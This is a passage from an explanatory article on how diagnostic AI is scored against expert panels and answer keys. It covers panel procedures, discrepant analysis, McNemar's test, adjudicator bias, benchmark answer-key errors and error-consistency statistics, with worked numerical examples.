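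One way to test a panel is to check whether a different panel gives the same answers. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had two separate panels of three radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Finding | Two individuals | Two majority votes | Two panels after discussion |
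|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Lung nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Discussion worked well for fractures because radiologists mostly disagreed when one of them had overlooked a fracture, which they could see once they knew where it was. Accepting a fracture if any of the three had reported it worked just as well, with an α of 0.75. With nodules, radiologists also disagreed about whether a faint spot was real, and discussion didn't bring the two panels closer. A model's score for nodules would therefore depend heavily on which three radiologists were on the panel. Even high agreement would not prove the panels right, since all of the radiologists saw the same X-rays and had similar training.

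### How to run a panel

Before a panel starts, researchers need to define the possible answers and decide how to combine the experts' opinions. The FDA recommends that they do this independently of the new test's results, and ideally before they collect any samples.

Each expert should then judge every case alone. If the experts begin with a discussion, a confident or senior colleague can sway the others, and nobody will know how much they agreed beforehand. *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (Schaekermann, Cai and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure that avoids this. Three retina specialists separately labelled 499 photographs and agreed on 329. They then took turns reviewing the other 170, and at each turn the specialist could change the diagnosis and explain why in a written discussion. The review of a photograph ended when all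 three agreed, or after 15 turns.

Written reasons make it easier for a minority with good evidence to persuade the majority. On one of the X-rays in the study by Duggan and colleagues, most of the panel thought the heart was a normal size. The radiologist who disagreed measured the heart against the width of the chest and convinced the others. The radiologists worked online without knowing who their colleagues were, so seniority could not influence them. They settled 88% of their disagreements within two rounds. Working online doesn't seem to make the answers worse, since panels that worked this way in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* gave almost the same grades as the baseline procedure.

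The panel also needs more information than the people and models it is judging. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of hip fractures*, three radiologists and two surgeons settled each diagnosis using later X-rays, CT and MRI scans where available, and hospital records. They did not see the AI system's answers. With this extra information, a panel can correct a mistake that all its members would have made from the first X-ray.

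Sometimes the panel has to assess the model's answer directly, because there are many ways to word a correct diagnosis. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), two specialists reviewed each patient separately, agreed on a diagnosis, and only then scored the language model's diagnosis. This order prevents the model's answer from influencing theirs. When a panel scores both doctors and models, it should also see their answers in the same format, without knowing which came from a model, because experts may trust or distrust a machine for reasons unrelated to the patient.

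Some researchers deliberately leave out discussion between the experts. *Ran Score* (2026) did this to preserve the normal variation between radiologists. Six radiologists separately labelled the findings in written X-ray reports, and an answer counted as correct if at least four of them gave it. The study also excluded uncertain cases, which include some of those where a model has most room to do better than the experts. The FDA warns that leaving out difficult cases makes a device look better than it will be in practice.

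Readers can't always tell whether a study followed a sound procedure. In *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025), Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues reviewed 318 studies that used expert panels. Nearly a third of the studies tested software such as AI. The typical panel had three experts, but 40 studies did not report the panel's size. Research on eye-imaging AI has similar gaps. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets that researchers used to measure accuracy. One person had labelled the images in 29 of them, two people in 43, and three or more in 41. The researchers didn't specify the number for the other 54.

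Giving two panels a few of the same cases takes little extra work and shows how often they agree. *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of tests for an ear condition, divided its patients between two panels but assigned 20 of them to both for this purpose.

### When the model helps to set the answer

If the model's own answer helps to determine the correct one, the model gets credit for agreeing with itself. Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of a study by Ndiaye and colleagues in their commentary, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*. The study compared commercial software with 11 radiologists on 50 sets of X-rays of dogs and cats, and concluded that the software did almost as well as the best radiologist. According to the commentary, the correct answer for each finding was the median opinion of the software and the radiologists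 who had read the case. On average, fewer than six radiologists had read each case.

If four radiologists are evenly split on whether a finding is abnormal, the software's vote decides the answer, so the software is right by definition. When the radiologists largely agree, its vote changes nothing. Each radiologist's vote also counted towards the answer, so we can't tell from the commentary how much the software gained overall. But its vote mattered most on the closest calls, which are also the hardest to settle without an independent test.

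Even with this help, the software caught only 69% of the abnormalities. Joslyn and colleagues note that calling every finding normal would have been right 84% of the time. The study also classed findings as clear or ambiguous by how much the observers agreed, and again counted the software as an observer. A clear abnormality that the software missed could therefore look more ambiguous than it was.

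In other studies, the model influenced the reference answer at a different stage. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* tested an AI system for detecting blood clots in the lungs. If the system and the original radiology report agreed, their shared answer counted as correct, so a clot that both had missed counted as no clot. If they disagreed, two doctors who could see the system's answer reviewed the scan. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, specialists adjudicated some of the retinal photographs. For the rest, a grade counted as correct if the algorithm and the human grader agreed on it. Reviewing only the disagreements causes other problems, which the next section covers.

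A model can also influence the answer key indirectly, by making suggestions to the experts who write it. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, compared labels that five readers gave to cells on breast-cancer slides, first without an algorithm's suggestions and later with them. An AI system that had not made the suggestions agreed with the readers about 55% of the time in both conditions. But in about a fifth of 5,188 pairs of labels, the reader agreed with that system in one condition and not the other, and the changes in the two directions almost cancelled out. Ordinary inconsistency could also explain the changes, as could practice, since the readers always worked without suggestions first. Olayinka recommends that researchers report whether AI influenced the labels and, if so, whether it was the same system they are testing.

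The model and the answer key can also share errors because they come from the same source. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without help from a model trained on labels from a public repository. Scored against that repository's labels, the students improved from 60.4% to 65.3% with the model's help. If some diseased knees are wrongly labelled healthy in the repository, a model trained on those labels may learn the same error, and a student who follows the model will be marked correct.

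A radiologist and two trainees then graded the same knees without seeing the repository's labels. They judged 23 of the 50 to be borderline. They found disease in 5 knees labelled healthy in the repository, and never the reverse. On the 27 knees that weren't borderline, the students improved from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could have been due to chance.

The benefit may still be real. The students still did slightly better with the model's help, although the gain was only about half as large, and a real benefit would be harder to detect with barely half of the X-rays left. The new panel is also not clearly a better standard than the repository, since its members agreed poorly before they discussed the cases and generally gave higher grades. The experiment shows that a result can be statistically convincing under one reasonable standard and uncertain under another.

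### Errors in the answer key

A few errors in an answer key do little harm while models are mediocre. Suppose the key to a set of yes-or-no questions is wrong on 5% of them, and the models' errors are unrelated to the key's. A model that is right on 60% of the questions then scores 59%, and one that is right on 70% scores 68%, so the better model is still clearly ahead.

Near the top of the scale, the test mostly measures how closely each model matches the answer key's mistakes, so a less accurate model can outscore a more accurate one. If the key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a model that is right on 99% of them, with errors unrelated to the key's, scores about 94%. A model that repeats four fifths of the key's errors and makes no others is right on only 96% of the questions but scores 99%.

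Two 2026 reviews of AI benchmarks found this problem in practice. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix reported faults in real software, and automated tests check whether each fix works. OpenAI's audit, published in February 2026, covered 138 of the 500 problems, all ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those 138, or about 16% of the full benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

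The audit covered problems that models often fail. Tests that reject correct fixes make such failures more likely, so these flaws were most common among the audited problems, and the 59.4% is not an estimate for the other 362. The audit was also less likely to find tests that accept wrong fixes, because models would tend to pass those problems.

If the 82 flawed tests accepted only the original programmers' fix, a perfect programmer who solved those problems differently would score about 84%. A model could score higher by memorizing the original fixes, and OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Higher scores among the best models might therefore come from memorization rather than programming ability. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

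FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In June 2026 its developer, Epoch AI, released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Unlike OpenAI's figure, this is a share of the whole collection, and some of the errors may be in the wording of a question rather than in its answer. The hardest tier has 43 problems in the corrected version, down from 50, so a single wrong answer in the key would lower a flawless model's score on that tier by 2.3 percentage points. Mathematicians can correct such a mistake by checking the derivation, even one produced by a model, whereas radiologists who disagree about a faint spot on an X-ray may need another scan or a biopsy.

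## What do disagreements between model and expert show?

A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so whenever a model and an expert disagree on one, exactly one of them is right. Take the first example of 1,000 scans, where biopsies and follow-up established every answer, and give each group of scans a letter:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | *a* = 850 | *b* = 70 |
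| **Model wrong** | *c* = 50 | *d* = 30 |

The model is right on *a* + *b* scans and the expert on *a* + *c*. With *n* scans in total, the difference in accuracy is

(*a* + *b*)/*n* − (*a* + *c*)/*n* = (*b* − *c*)/*n* = (70 − 50)/1,000 = 2 percentage points

The scans on which the model and the expert agree don't affect the gap between their accuracies, because both are right or both are wrong. If both were wrong on all 880 of these scans, their accuracies would be 7% and 5%, still a gap of 2 points. An investigator who only wants to know which of them is more accurate therefore needs biopsies for the 120 scans on which they disagree, not for all 1,000.

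### Could the difference be luck?

The model won 70 of the 120 disagreements. If it were no more accurate than the expert in the long run, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the model would win about 60. A test that Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947 measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = 20² / 120 = 3.33

Two equally accurate judges would produce a value at least this large about 7% of the time (p ≈ 0.07). By convention, researchers want a p-value below 0.05 before they rule out luck, so these scans don't quite establish that the model is better. With 2,000 scans and the same proportions, the model would be right in 140 disagreements and the expert in 100. The gap would still be 2 points, but the test value would rise to 40²/240 = 6.67 and p would fall to about 0.01, making luck a much less likely explanation.

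McNemar's test ignores the agreements. A model that wins by 70 to 50 gets the same p-value whether the study has 1,000 scans or 100,000, although in the second case the gap is only 0.02 points. Researchers should therefore also report the gap and its margin of error. The gap's standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The standard error for the 1,000 scans is 1.09 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to 4.1 points. For the 2,000 scans, the interval is about 0.5 to 3.5 points.

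These calculations assume the cases are independent. If the 120 disagreements came from 40 patients with three scans each, they could amount to little more than 40 separate pieces of evidence. The FDA assumes in its guidance that each patient contributes only one sample.

### What happens when only the disagreements are reviewed?

Because the disagreements determine which judge is more accurate, investigators often review only those cases and use the results to calculate each judge's accuracy. Laboratory scientists call this discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. They run a new test and an existing one on every specimen, then run a third test, called the resolver, only on the specimens where the first two disagree. They count the resolver's result as correct for those specimens and the shared result as correct for the rest.

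Even with a perfect resolver, this method gives the wrong accuracies for the 1,000 scans:

| | Every scan checked | Only disagreements checked |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 92% | 95% |
| Expert's accuracy | 90% | 93% |
| Gap | 2 points | 2 points |
| Model's errors | 80 | 50 |
| Expert's errors | 100 | 70 |

Discrepant analysis counts the 30 scans that both the model and the expert misread as correct, which raises both accuracies by 3 points. The gap between the accuracies stays the same, but the ratio between the error rates changes. The model actually makes 20% fewer errors than the expert, but appears to make 29% fewer under discrepant analysis.

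The exaggeration grows with the number of shared errors. If the model and the expert had both misread 330 of the 880 scans on which they agree, the model would make 380 errors to the expert's 400, which is 5% fewer. Discrepant analysis would still give a figure of 29% fewer. This is a particular concern for a model trained on the expert's labels, because it may have learned the expert's regular mistakes.

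Evaluations of medical AI still use this method. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, doctors looked for lesions in video from a camera that patients swallow, once with an AI system's help and once without. A finding recorded in both readings counted as correct, and a third doctor reviewed only the findings on which the readings differed. Nobody checked for lesions that both readings had missed.

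Fewer errors escape review when more readers check each case. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 head scans that two radiologists and three AI systems checked for bleeding inside the skull. All five found no bleeding on 3,517. The researchers adjudicated the other 385, including any on which all five had reported bleeding, and confirmed 176 cases. A bleed could go unreviewed only if all five readers missed it.

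Even so, a small error rate among the 3,517 unreviewed scans would matter. If 1% of them showed a bleed, there would be 35 more cases. A reader who found 160 of the 176 confirmed cases would seem to have a sensitivity of 91%, but the true figure would be 76% (160 of 211).

### Why does a coin toss improve the score?

Discrepant analysis can also make a model look better than it is when the reviewer picks labels at random. Suppose the model scores 88% against the expert's labels. For each of the 120 disagreements, the investigator tosses a coin and changes the label to the model's answer if it lands heads. About 60 labels change, and the model's score rises to about 94%, above its true accuracy of 92%.

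A much worse model would gain just as much. If the model had been right in only 20 of the 120 disagreements, its true accuracy would be 87%, but the coin would still raise its score to about 94%. A review of disagreements can turn them into agreements but not the reverse, so the model's score on the new test can only rise or stay the same.

McAdam (2000) makes this point about laboratory tests in *Discrepant Analysis*. In his example, tossing a fair coin to settle 40 discrepant results raises the new test's apparent sensitivity to 92.1% and its apparent specificity to 97.5%.

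The expert would also score about 94% with the coin, so the model and the expert would tie. The inflated score is misleading mainly when a study reports it only for the model, or when a reader compares it with a score another study calculated differently.

A few disagreements can substantially change a test's reported accuracy. *Verification of the ProPneumo-1 assay for the simultaneous detection of Mycoplasma pneumoniae* compared a new test for *Chlamydophila pneumoniae*, another bacterium that causes respiratory infections, with an existing one on 58 specimens, and the two disagreed on three. After the researchers retested discordant specimens with another method, the new test's reported sensitivity rose from 91% to 100% and its specificity from 96% to 100%. The new test may have been right about all three, but retesting only discordant specimens could not have lowered either figure.

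The practice continues in *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, a 2026 study of a test for infections of the brain and its lining. It reports that positive agreement "improved to 95.3%" after further testing of 62 discrepant results, 34 of which remained unresolved. By contrast, *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports an investigation of its discrepant results but leaves the original performance figures unchanged, so readers can learn why the tests disagreed without mistaking the review for a new measurement of accuracy.

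Some researchers review disagreements in only one direction. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* describes a review of 11 cases with CT scans in which an AI system flagged a rib fracture that the radiologist's report didn't mention. Such a review can reveal fractures that radiologists missed, but not fractures that the AI system missed. The researchers rightly presented their review as exploratory.

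### The dispute among microbiologists

Researchers developed discrepant analysis to solve a real problem. In the 1990s, new tests that make many copies of a germ's DNA began to detect chlamydia infections that the older method, growing the bacteria in cell culture, had missed. If culture counts as the correct answer, every extra infection that the new test finds counts as a false alarm. Likewise, if a model outperforms the expert who labelled its test cases, its correct answers count as errors wherever the expert was wrong.

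Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, describe the usual solution. Researchers ran one or more further tests on specimens that were positive on the new test but negative in culture, and reclassified the patient as infected if those tests confirmed the infection.

Defenders of discrepant analysis claimed that its estimates of specificity were typically less biased than those from culture, and that little appreciable bias remained. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, disputed these claims and argued that the method breaks a basic principle of diagnostic testing. The FDA later made a similar objection. The new test's result partly determines which specimens get a further test, so a test not yet validated affects its own score.

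The criticism was slow to change practice. Hadgu (2000), in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*, reported more than 100 articles using the method in a single journal. McAdam (2001), in *Author's Reply*, called the method's frequent use "surprising and disappointing".

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) explain in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that when a new test is judged against an existing one, errors in the existing test usually make the new one look worse than it is, sometimes by a lot. They cite a hypothetical test whose true sensitivity is 98% but appears to be 67.1%. This can happen when a disease is rare, because many of the existing test's positive results are then false alarms, and each one that the new test correctly clears is counted as a miss.

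Discrepant analysis raises the estimate, sometimes bringing it closer to the truth and sometimes overshooting. Hawkins and colleagues show that neither the original nor the revised estimate is always less biased. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) reports that the method usually overestimates the new test's accuracy, by an amount that depends on the accuracy of all three tests and on how many specimens are abnormal. An investigator who reviews only the disagreements doesn't know these quantities, so can't tell whether the revised estimate is better. The critics therefore have the stronger case, especially since checking some of the agreements as well avoids the problem.

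### Can disagreements show how much better a model is?

The FDA advises against using results revised by discrepant analysis to estimate accuracy or agreement. It says that reviewing the disagreements between two tests can show which is right more often, if a reference standard is used to resolve them, but that "you cannot quantify how much more".

That seems to contradict the exact gap of 2 points for the 1,000 scans. The FDA's own example shows what the remark means. It concerns the 220 people from the FDA's earlier example, 51 of whom have the condition. A new test and an existing one disagree on nine of them, and the reference standard agrees with the new test on eight and with the existing test on one. The new test is therefore right on seven more people, a gap of 3.2 points. But the nine disagreements don't show how many errors each test makes:

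| | Only disagreements checked | Everyone checked |
|---|---|---|
| New test's errors | 1 | 8 |
| Existing test's errors | 8 | 15 |
| New test's sensitivity | 45 of 46 (97.8%) | 44 of 51 (86.3%) |

The new test makes about half as many errors as the existing test, but looking only at the cases where they disagree makes it appear to make one eighth as many. Both tests missed the same six people with the condition and wrongly flagged the same healthy person, and discrepant analysis counts these seven shared errors as correct. It also overstates the new test's sensitivity by more than 11 percentage points.

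The disagreements don't show how large the gap in accuracy would be in another group of people, either. The new test found four more of the people with the condition than the existing test did, and correctly cleared three more of those without it. The FDA also imagines a study with four times as many healthy people, in which each test is as accurate as before on both ill and healthy people. The new test would then clear 12 more healthy people and still find four more ill ones. That makes 16 more correct results among 727 people, so the gap would fall from 3.2 percentage points to 2.2. To predict this change, an investigator has to know how many people in the original study were ill, and a review of nine people doesn't show how many of the other 211 were.

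The FDA is therefore right about the ratio of errors, sensitivity and specificity, and other populations. But its remark is too strong if taken literally, because the difference in overall accuracy within the study does follow from the disagreements.

### Checking some of the agreements

When investigators can't apply the reference standard to everyone, the FDA recommends applying it to all the disagreements and to a random sample of the agreements. For the 1,000 scans, an investigator might order biopsies for the 120 disagreements and for 200 of the 880 agreements. Both judges are wrong on about 3.4% of the agreements, so the sample should contain about seven shared errors.

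Each sampled agreement represents 880/200 = 4.4 scans, so the seven errors in the sample represent about 31 among all 880 agreements. Adding these to the errors found among the disagreements gives 81 errors for the model and 101 for the expert. Their estimated accuracies are therefore 91.9% and 89.9%, close to the true 92% and 90%. The investigator needed only 320 biopsies to obtain these estimates.

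The model is wrong on 57 of the 320 scans with biopsies, or 18%. This rate is higher than its error rate across all scans because the investigator deliberately included every disagreement. Without weighting to correct for this, the model would seem far less accurate than it is.

Seven errors in a sample of 200 are compatible with a true rate of about 1.7% to 7.0%, or 15 to 62 shared errors. With 15, the model would be 93.5% accurate and make 24% fewer errors than the expert. With 62, it would be 88.8% accurate and make 15% fewer. Both reductions are smaller than the 29% given by discrepant analysis. The model's accuracy is 2 percentage points above the expert's throughout this range, because each shared error lowers both accuracies equally.

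Hawkins and colleagues worked out the standard errors for this kind of design and illustrated them with invented results for 3,000 people:

| | Existing test positive | Existing test negative |
|---|---|---|
| **New test positive** | 1,800 people, 95% of them ill | 600 people, 40% of them ill |
| **New test negative** | 200 people, 15% of them ill | 400 people, 15% of them ill |

The percentages come from applying a perfect resolver to 200 people in each group. If the existing test counts as correct, the new test finds 1,800 of 2,000 ill people, a sensitivity of 90%. Suppose an investigator corrects only the disagreements. Of the 600 people whom only the new test flagged, 240 are ill and now count as correctly flagged. Of the 200 whom only the existing test flagged, 30 are ill and still count as misses. The new test's sensitivity is then 2,040 of 2,070, or 98.6%.

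Checking the agreements as well changes both parts of that fraction. Only 95% of the 1,800 people whom both tests flagged are ill, so the new test correctly flagged 1,710 + 240 = 1,950 people. Of the 400 people whom both tests cleared, 15% are ill, so the new test missed 30 + 60 = 90. Its sensitivity is 1,950 of 2,040, or 95.6%. In this example, treating the existing test as correct underestimates sensitivity by 5.6 points, and reviewing only the disagreements overestimates it by 3 points.

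Hawkins and colleagues used the resolver 800 times for a margin of error of about 1.4 points. They calculate that they would have needed about 1,450 uses for the same precision if they had not used the existing test's results to guide the sampling. They also sampled the two kinds of agreement separately, because shared misses and shared false alarms affect sensitivity and specificity differently.

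Detecting rare errors that readers share requires larger samples. If the researchers had rechecked 300 of the 3,517 head scans that all five readers cleared, and the recheck had found no bleeds, the true rate of missed bleeds could still be as high as about 1%. That is about 35 missed bleeds, compared with the 176 they confirmed. They would have to recheck many more scans to rule out a substantial effect on sensitivity.

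### What if the adjudicator makes mistakes?

In the cases so far, the resolver has always been right. Without a biopsy, another expert often has to settle the disagreements, and that expert may struggle with the same scans as the first.

Suppose another radiologist adjudicates the 120 disagreements by looking at the same scans. When the first expert is wrong, the adjudicator sides with the expert 40% of the time. When the model is wrong, the adjudicator sides with the expert 95% of the time. On average, the results are:

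| | Adjudicator sides with model | Adjudicator sides with expert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| **Expert right** | 2.5 | 47.5 | 50 |
| **Total** | 44.5 | 75.5 | 120 |

The model actually won by 70 to 50, but it now appears to have lost by 75.5 to 44.5, so its accuracy seems to be 3.1 points below the expert's instead of 2 points above. McNemar's test also supports the wrong conclusion more strongly than the right one, giving 31²/120 = 8.0 with a p-value of about 0.005, compared with 0.07 for the true result. A larger study with the same adjudicator would make the wrong conclusion look even more certain.

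This adjudicator is right on about 75% of the disagreements. The reversal happens because the adjudicator's errors mostly favour one side. With a 25% error rate whichever side was right, the adjudicator would side with the model in 65 disagreements and with the expert in 55, which would halve the model's lead but not reverse it.

Such a lopsided pattern can arise without prejudice against machines. If radiologists learn to dismiss a certain kind of faint shadow, the adjudicator will dismiss it too, even without knowing which answer came from the model. Hiding the source of each answer prevents favouritism but doesn't remove mistakes that come from shared training. The pattern can also favour the model, because an adjudicator who has learned to rely on a similar AI system may accept the model's errors.

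A short formula shows how good the model would have to be to overcome such an adjudicator. Let *m* be the share of disagreements on which the model is right. Let *e* be how often the adjudicator sides with the expert when the expert is wrong, and *f* how often the adjudicator sides with the model when the model is wrong. The model then appears to win this share of the disagreements:

apparent share = *m*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *m*)*f*

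With *e* = 0.40 and *f* = 0.05, the share of disagreements the model appears to win is 0.05 + 0.55*m*. This is more than half only if *m* is above about 0.82, so the model would have to be right on at least 99 of the 120 disagreements to appear ahead.

An investigator who knows *e* and *f* can work backwards from the apparent result:

*m* = (apparent share − *f*) / (1 − *e* − *f*)

Here the apparent share is 44.5/120, or 37.1%, and the formula correctly gives *m* = 0.583, or 70 disagreements. But the answer depends heavily on *e*. If the investigator thought *e* was 0.20, the same 44.5 apparent wins would imply the model was right on about 51 disagreements, so the expert would seem the better judge. To estimate *e* and *f*, the investigator needs results from a biopsy or another decisive test for some of the disagreements, ideally chosen at random.

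The FDA warns that using a third test to settle disagreements between a new test and an existing one can provide little or no usable information about the new test's performance, unless the third test is a reference standard. It also considers repeating either original test uninformative. That is slightly too strict for experts reading scans, because an expert who looks again may notice a tumour they missed the first time, although a second look won't help with a sign they have learned to ignore.

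A review that almost always favours either the model or the expert is therefore hard to interpret. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, an AI system's findings differed in some way from the radiologists' reports on 546 of 650 scans. A specialist chest radiologist reviewed these scans and agreed with the original report on all but two. The radiologists may have been right almost every time, or the specialist may have shared their conventions about which small spots to report and how to measure them. The verdicts alone don't show how much each explanation contributed.

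### Questions with more than two answers

When there are more than two possible answers, a model and an expert can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose they grade 1,000 photographs of the retina on a five-point scale and agree on 700. Of the other 300, the model is right on 130, the expert on 110, and neither on 60.

The gap in accuracy is still (130 − 110)/1,000 = 2 percentage points, because the 60 photographs that both judges got wrong lower both accuracies equally, whether or not the two wrong grades match. McNemar's test uses only the 240 photographs on which exactly one judge is right and gives 20²/240 = 1.67, with a p-value of about 0.20.

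They can still distort the result if the adjudicator has to choose one of the two grades. Suppose the adjudicator judges the other 240 photographs perfectly but picks the expert's grade on 45 of these 60. The expert then appears to win 155 to 145. The adjudicator therefore needs to be able to answer "neither". Assigning a grade before seeing the other two avoids the problem.

On an ordered scale, the size of an error matters too. If an eye has severe disease, a model that grades it healthy makes a worse mistake than an expert who grades it moderate, but both grades count as wrong. Investigators can instead compare the average size of the errors. Agreements still cancel out, because the two judges' errors are then the same size. But the adjudicator has to establish the correct grade or measurement for each disagreement, not just which judge was right.

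The number of disagreements also depends on how investigators define them. In the lung study, two readings counted as agreeing only if they matched on the presence, number, size and location of nodules. By that standard, the AI system and the reports agreed on 16% of the scans. Of the 546 scans with a discrepancy, 206 involved only findings that would not have led to any action. Comparing the readings only on whether the patient needed follow-up would have produced fewer disagreements.

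Agreement is often better evidence of a correct answer when there are many possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, two judges who are both wrong always agree. If they misread a handwritten digit independently, and each wrong digit is equally likely, they choose the same wrong one only a ninth of the time, so treating agreements as correct does much less harm. But wrong answers often aren't spread so evenly. In the test on Colombian law, language models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. A model trained on an expert's labels may learn which wrong answer the expert tends to give.

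## How is better judgement told apart from a different set of mistakes?

On the 1,000 scans, the model made 80 errors and the expert made 100. They made 30 of the same errors, so the model avoided 70 of the expert's errors and made 50 that the expert did not. Those 50 could be false alarms or missed cancers, and they could be spread over all patients or fall mostly on one group. To tell whether the model judges better or only differently, an investigator has to check which kinds of errors each made and which patients they affected.

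### How much do the mistakes overlap?

Error consistency is how far two judges err on the same cases beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure it with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, or κ:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

"Observed" is the share of cases on which both judges are right or both are wrong, which is 0.88 for the model and the expert. "Expected" is what that share would be if their errors were independent. They would then both be right on 0.92 × 0.90 = 82.8% of the scans and both wrong on 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.8%, for an expected share of 0.836. So κ is 0.044/0.164, or about 0.27. The model and the expert are both wrong on 30 scans, compared with about 8 if their errors were independent.

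A κ of 1 means that two judges err on exactly the same cases, and 0 means that their errors overlap only as much as chance would produce. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to read the values in between. If two judges are equally accurate, and one copies the other on some share of the cases and answers the rest independently, κ equals that share. The model therefore errs roughly as if it had copied the expert on 27% of the scans.

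None of this shows which judge is better. If the expert had been right on 92% of the scans and the model on 90%, with the same 30 shared errors, κ would still be 0.27. A high κ doesn't mean a model is good either. In the earlier example of 300 scans with a misleading shadow, the model that always gives the majority answer has a κ of 0.74 with a typical expert, although the model is ten percentage points less accurate. A flawless model has a κ of 0 with any expert who makes mistakes.

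### People and image networks

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues used κ to compare people with networks that recognise objects. Both were right about 96% of the time on ordinary photographs, which left few errors to compare, so the researchers also used line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. People and 16 networks sorted the same images into 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair.

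On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, κ averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. It reached 0.79 between two networks of different designs. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks very probably recognise objects in different ways. They also note that two judges can make similar errors for different reasons, so similar errors don't show that the judges work in the same way.

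Those networks were less accurate than people on the altered images. On silhouettes, for example, people were right 75% of the time and networks 54%. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking with newer networks. They distorted photographs in six artificial ways, such as covering them with shapes or rebuilding them from small tiles, and asked 19 people to name the objects. The best person was right on 55.2% of the images and the best network on 67.5%. But κ between networks and people was low. Li and colleagues give its range as 0.15 to 0.45 in one place and 0 to 0.4 in another, and say it matches the range for older networks.

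So networks whose errors differed from people's to a similar degree did worse than people in one study and better in the other. The researchers could tell whether the networks did better or worse only because they knew what each photograph showed.

### What can distort κ?

In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) argue that κ depends partly on the gap between two judges' accuracies, and not only on how similar their errors are. On the silhouettes, κ could not have exceeded about 0.56 even if people had been right on every image that the networks got right, because people were also right on many that the networks got wrong.

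The other is decision bias, a general preference for some answers. If two networks both call doubtful images "car", they will err on many of the same images even if they otherwise have little in common. The networks in the 2020 study had learned 1,000 narrow categories, and the researchers combined these into 16 in a way that made the networks favour some answers. When Qian and colleagues replaced this way of combining categories with one fitted to the task, the very high κ between networks largely disappeared.

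The same study also compared the networks' decisions with decisions inferred from recordings of two monkeys' brains. On average, κ was 0.23 between networks, 0.22 between the monkeys, and 0.13 between a network and a monkey. The networks still differed from the monkeys, but they were no longer unusually similar to one another.

Chance also affects estimates of κ. Klein and colleagues calculate that with 400 cases, the 95% confidence interval for κ can span about 0.2, and they recommend at least 1,000 cases. They also advise choosing cases on which accuracy is around 75% and no higher than 90%, because very accurate judges make too few errors to compare. The 1,000 scans are easier than they advise, and the interval for their κ runs from about 0.17 to 0.36. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed earlier image studies, the difference between people and networks remained, but many differences between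 networks did not.

A positive κ doesn't prove that a model has copied the expert, because both can make mistakes on the same hard cases. Suppose two judges are always right on 600 easy scans and each right on 75% of 400 hard ones, where they err independently. Each is right on 90% overall. They are both right or both wrong on 85% of the scans, compared with the 82% expected from their overall accuracy alone, so κ is 0.17 although neither has influenced the other.

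Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, examined the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Pairs of models seemed to agree far more than their accuracies would explain, but most of the excess vanished once the researchers allowed some questions to be harder than others, and some pairs then agreed slightly less than expected. This correction can also go too far, because the researchers had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, and a mistake that nearly all the models share looks just like a hard question.

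For a model trained on experts' labels, a useful comparison is therefore the κ between two experts on the same scans. If two radiologists who have never worked together also reach 0.27, the model's errors overlap with its teacher's no more than one expert's do with another's. If they reach only 0.10, the model has probably learned some of its teacher's personal mistakes.

When there are more than two possible answers, κ also doesn't reflect which wrong answer each judge gave. In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) found that a Vision Transformer, a newer kind of network than a ResNet, made more humanlike errors as measured by κ. But when they compared which wrong categories the networks chose, the ResNet was closer to people.

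### Has the model improved or only moved its threshold?

A model can look better than an expert merely because it says yes more readily. Suppose 1,000 people take a test and 100 of them are ill:

| | Ill people found | Ill people missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
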